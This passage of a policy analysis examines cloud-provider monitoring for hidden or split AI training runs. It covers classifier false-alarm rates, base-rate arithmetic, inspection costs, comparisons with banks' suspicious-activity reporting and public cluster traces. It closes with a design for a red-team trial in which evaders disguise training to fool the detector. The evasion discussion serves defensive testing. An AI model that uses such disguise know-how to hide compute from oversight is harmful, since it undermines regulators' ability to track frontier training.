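*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute thresholds as a way to identify potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. They were never meant to measure danger precisely, and Erben and colleagues think they work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold by its capabilities, but that requires testing the finished model, and a cloud provider's records can't replace those tests.

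Test results could also expose undeclared compute. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the amount of training their developers report. A surprisingly strong model might come from a hidden data centre, a better algorithm or training on answers from a competitor's model, and investigators could not tell which from the score alone. But this check works even if the developer trained the model on its own hardware, as long as it releases the model or lets someone test it.

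The argument for partial monitoring is strongest while leading developers keep increasing their training compute. Erben and colleagues found that the industry had mostly used better algorithms to build more capable models instead of cutting spending on compute. If that continues, the most advanced models will stay above the thresholds, while cheaper imitations fall below them. Cloud monitoring would then cover the right kind of model, but only for developers that rent their chips.

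## How many false alarms would there be, and what tests are missing?

Most alarms would probably be false, even from an accurate detector, because few customers are likely to be hiding a training run. The number of alarms might still be manageable, since by a rough estimate perhaps a few hundred customers rent enough chips to be worth checking. The main studies of splitting have not tested their methods on real cloud records.

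### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose cloud providers run 10,000 large jobs that customers declare as something other than training, and 50 of them are hidden training. The providers use Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which recognised 98.9% of training and mislabelled 3.06% of other work as training.

| | Jobs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden training | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Other work | 9,950 | 304 | 9,646 |

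Only 49 of the 353 alarms, or about one in seven, are correct. The classifier is rarely wrong about any one job, but there are 199 other jobs for every hidden training run, so the small share it flags by mistake outnumbers the hidden runs it catches.

In Rahman and Tajdari's own data, 97.4% of the readings that the classifier labelled as training were training. The example uses the same classifier, but only 0.5% of its jobs were training, compared with 62% of their runs. If only five of the 10,000 jobs were hidden training, about one alarm in 60 would be right. Nobody knows how common hidden training is, so nobody can say what share of real alarms would be correct.

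Reducing the false-positive rate would help much more than improving detection, which is already close to 100%:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 304 | 49 | 14% |
| 1% | 100 | 49 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 49 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49 | 83% |

These figures assume that detection stays at 98.9%, but a provider that demanded more certainty before raising an alarm would miss more training. An unfamiliar disguise could also lower detection without reducing false alarms. If detection fell to 59%, the worst result for a disguise designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

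### Repeated readings of the same job

The 3.06% rate applies to a single 30-second reading, so a provider could wait for several matching readings. If errors were independent, the chance of three false readings in a row would be 0.0306³, or about 0.003%. The provider would then expect less than one false alarm among 9,950 innocent jobs and would still catch 48 of the 50 hidden runs.

The errors are not independent, however, because an innocent job that resembles training will usually continue to resemble it. If 1% of innocent jobs kept resembling training, about 100 false alarms would remain no matter how long the provider waited, and only one in three alarms would be correct.

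Rahman and Tajdari's experiment was too short to show how errors vary over weeks. Their 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each on average. They tested the classifier on 26,496 readings, but half of each reading overlapped with the next, and many came from the same run. So the number of independent tests is closer to the number of runs.

A provider would learn more from a different kind of evidence than from another thousand readings of the same kind, because a power meter, a storage record and a customer's explanation can all be misleading, but usually for different reasons. Their error rates would still need testing. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. The simulation by Kimpson, Baker and Graham does give false-positive rates, but only for buildings where one job dominates.

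### How many customers would need checking?

If providers checked only their largest customers, they would have far fewer than 10,000 cases. Seferis and Fist propose a speed limit that corresponds to about 900 chips of the H100's generation. Renting that many all year costs about $16 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is expensive, but many companies that will never train a frontier model could afford it.

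Cloud companies rarely disclose how many customers rent clusters of a particular size, so any estimate depends on guesses. If they rent out two million chips of this speed to companies other than the few largest AI developers, at most 2,200 customers could have 900 chips each. If half of those chips went to customers above the limit, there would be about 330 such customers renting an average of 3,000 chips each, or 100 renting an average of 10,000. A regulator could get a real count by asking a dozen large providers.

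The count will rise as chips improve, because fewer chips will be needed to reach the same limit. With Nvidia's GB200, 360 chips, or five racks of 72, would reach it. The Shanghai start-up that gained access to 2,300 of these chips in Indonesia had more than six times that number.

Baker and colleagues list the choice of which chips and clusters to monitor as a separate research problem. They write that the limit would ideally cover all the computing that could enable a serious violation and exclude everything else. For today's largest models, a limit of 900 chips covers the relevant computing fairly well, but it doesn't do well at excluding other computing.

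If 300 customers were above the limit and two of them were hiding training, a provider that inspected everyone would carry out 298 unnecessary inspections. If the classifier had the same error rate for customers as for readings, it would flag the two who were hiding training and about nine who weren't. Most of the alarms would still be false, but the provider would have only about eleven customers to investigate. Customers who openly said they were training would need a different check of whether they had reported the full amount.

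### What an inspection would involve

Heim and colleagues outline a process in which the provider verifies the customer's identity, asks what the hardware is for, compares the answer with automated classification, and investigates further when the result is uncertain. For customers that seem risky, they suggest borrowing from banks' enhanced due diligence, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the company's owners.

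The provider could settle many cases by checking its own records and talking to the customer. A company that says it runs a chatbot should have heavy traffic from users, and a weather service should have forecasts to show. If doubts remained, a specialist would need to see the customer's job schedule and training logs, and perhaps interview the engineers. The specialist might also rerun a small part of the declared work to check that it gives the same result. Baker and colleagues warn that this can be difficult because some workloads do not produce exactly the same output twice.

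Seferis and Fist assume that false alarms would be fairly cheap, but they do not estimate what inspections would cost. A rough calculation supports their assumption. If a provider spent 20 hours on each of the 300 customers, and specialists spent 200 hours on each of the eleven flagged ones, the work would take 8,200 hours a year. That is four or five full-time staff, or about $1.2 million at an assumed $150 an hour. The 300 customers would pay at least $4.8 billion a year in rent.

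The 20 hours are comparable to the time a bank needs to report a suspicious customer. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a survey in which banks reported an average of 21.41 hours, against an official estimate of 1.98 hours. The official estimate left out the time spent running the monitoring system and reviewing alerts. A government would make the same mistake if it counted only the time spent on the final inspection of AI customers.

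An innocent customer may worry less about the cost of an inspection than about revealing confidential information. Training logs show how a company builds its models, and records from an inference service may contain its users' private questions. The cloud provider inspecting them may also be a competitor. These are good reasons to begin with the provider's own records and to give the customer's logs only to an independent specialist bound by confidentiality.

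Seferis and Fist do not say who would pay for investigations. Banks pay for theirs and recover the cost from customers. If cloud providers paid for every investigation, they would have a reason to set their detectors to raise few alarms. If the government paid for everything, providers would have little reason to avoid careless referrals. One sensible division would be for providers to pay for the first check and the regulator to pay for the specialist. Charging customers for inspections that cleared them would be hard to defend and could drive them to providers outside the scheme.

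### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have far more practice with false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 American banks about their activity in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so 4% of alerts led to a report. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of those reports led to further enquiries from law enforcement. Together, these rates imply roughly one enquiry for every 600 alerts, although the second rate is a median, not an overall average.

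Structuring, the closest parallel to splitting a training run, made up 18% of alerts at the banks that recorded the type of activity. Only 3,545 of those banks' structuring reports led to follow-up enquiries in the year.

The Bank Policy Institute represents large banks and wants lighter rules, so it has an interest in showing that the system is wasteful. Investigators may use a report without contacting the bank again, so a report that prompts no enquiry is not necessarily a false alarm. Still, the burden was large, as the 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this work.

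*The State of AML Compliance in 2026*, a newer but weaker source from the market-research firm Liminal, reports that a quarter of banks have a false-positive rate above 40%. This almost certainly means the share of alerts that are wrong, not the share of innocent customers flagged. In the example of 10,000 jobs, 86% of the classifier's alerts would be wrong. Liminal also found that 53% of respondents spent at least an hour on each alert, and it blames incomplete and scattered data more than badly tuned rules. Cloud providers that each held only part of a customer's records would have the same difficulty.

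The number of reports depends heavily on where the government sets the limit. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the $10,000 limit for cash reports had not changed since 1972. Had it risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports each year since 2014. They filed 20.5 million cash reports and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Law enforcement agencies looked at only a small percentage of the cash reports.

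A fixed limit on computing speed would become outdated in a similar way, as faster chips brought smaller companies above it. But regulators could not simply raise the limit, because algorithms are improving too. They would have to rely more on judgement about which customers to examine. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports, has proposed a similar shift in bank regulation, giving banks more freedom to concentrate on higher-risk activity.

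### Public data for testing

Researchers who want to measure false alarms need records from real clusters. Several organisations have published some, but each collection lacks something important:

| Data | What it contains | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google cluster traces | How jobs share a large company's servers | Mostly ordinary computing, not large-scale AI training |
| Alibaba cluster traces | Jobs on a commercial AI platform | Mostly small jobs |
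| MIT SuperCloud | Chip measurements from more than 3,000 AI jobs | Researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware |
| ACME trace, Shanghai AI Lab | 880,000 job records from March to August 2023, including language-model training | One laboratory's jobs, now three years old |
| Azure inference traces, Microsoft | More than 44 million requests over nine days | No training |

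Seferis and Fist say that the public datasets do not represent frontier training. The ACME trace comes closest because it includes language model pretraining. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes both this trace and the Azure data. It also notes that many datasets in a widely used public list are outdated, and that the researchers who made detailed power measurements of H100 servers during training did not release them.

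To test for splitting, a tester needs more recent data and also has to know which jobs trained the same model, which an ordinary trace does not record. Such a trace also would not usually include jobs from customers who were trying to deceive the provider. Researchers could create some of these cases themselves with the code Rahman and Tajdari have released for their workloads and disguises. Rahman and Tajdari have also invited others to try to defeat their classifier.

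### Has a cloud provider tried it?

None of the main studies of splitting describes a trial by a cloud provider. Reuel and colleagues list detecting work that a customer has divided among accounts, providers or clusters as an open challenge. Ansari adds that no one has tested how accurate and complete cloud providers' reports are when customers try to evade reporting.

Providers may have run private trials, since they already look for fraud and other abuse. The closest public examples are Huawei's and Alibaba's fault-finding systems, but their results don't show how often the systems would miss a hidden connection or report one that doesn't exist.

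The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, tested whether a view of an entire payment system could help banks find criminals. Its *Project Hertha* used simulated data covering 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. Compared with a model of banks monitoring accounts in isolation, the system-wide view helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts and improved results by 26% for types of crime they had not seen before. A central body for cloud providers would likewise need to improve on what providers can find by monitoring accounts in isolation.

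An earlier BIS project, Aurora, found that pooling data could reduce false positives by up to 80%, but BIS still concluded that real-world trials were essential. Criminals in simulated data do only what the designers thought of, and so would developers in a simulated cloud.

### A convincing test

A convincing test would use real telemetry from at least three providers with different kinds of chips and customers. Testers could send the detector to each provider to run privately, so the providers would not have to hand over their records. Each provider would return only coded reports, which a mock central body would combine.

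The testers would then add training runs whose history they knew. They would split some between accounts at one provider and others between companies, in sequence and in parallel, with ordinary and low-communication training. They would also need innocent cases that looked as similar as possible:

- a long run that restarted after breakdowns
- one customer training three unrelated models on identical hardware
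- a large inference service with many simultaneous users
- a scientific simulation across several sites
- a company fine-tuning a model it had downloaded

The most important comparison is between three jobs that continue training one model and three jobs that train separate models. A detector that flagged both would be measuring the customer's size, which a simple limit on chips can already do. Testers should report both the detector's overall performance and how much it improved on that limit.

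One team should design the hidden runs, another should operate the detector, and a third should keep the answers. No team's sales or funding should depend on the method's success. Some evaders should know only roughly how the detector works, and others should have a copy. All the evaders should be free to write their own low-level chip software. Rahman and Tajdari's disguises all used PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models, and they acknowledge that a developer who controlled the chip more directly might evade detection better.

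The teams should agree on what counts as success before the test begins, so that nobody can adjust the target afterwards. They should count whole runs and customers, not 30-second readings. The table lists possible targets and the fewest cases, all classified correctly, that would support each one with 95% confidence, assuming the cases are independent.

| Target | Smallest perfect result |
|---|---|
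| Detect at least 90% of split runs | 29 split runs, with none missed |
| Flag at most 1% of innocent customers | About 300 customers, with none flagged |
| Flag at most 0.1% of innocent customers | About 3,000 customers, with none flagged |

If only a few hundred customers exceed the limit, a single trial could not confirm the 0.1% target. Testers would have to include smaller customers, whose work may differ, or accept a less certain result. They should also report a separate detection rate for each method of splitting, because an average could hide complete failure against one of them.

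The hidden runs would have to be much smaller than a frontier run. A full run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $166 million at $2 per chip-hour. A hidden run split into three one-day jobs on 1,000 chips each would cost about $144,000, so 29 of them would cost $4.2 million. Each hidden run would use about a thousandth of the American threshold, so the testers would have to scale down the detector's limits to match.

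A provider could test the method at full scale on the records of a real frontier run, if the developer agreed. It could split the records wherever the run restarted, assign the pieces to invented accounts and see whether the detector put them back together. This would cost little, but it would not test the detector against attempts to disguise a run.

A good test result would not stay valid indefinitely. Reuel and colleagues say that classification methods have to keep up with changes in hardware, software and algorithms. A new generation of chips, a new training method or a change in how large inference services work would be a reason to repeat the test. Providers would also need to tell whoever runs the detector how each investigation ended. In Project Hertha, false positives increased when the system received no regular feedback on its earlier alerts, according to Payment Expert (2025).
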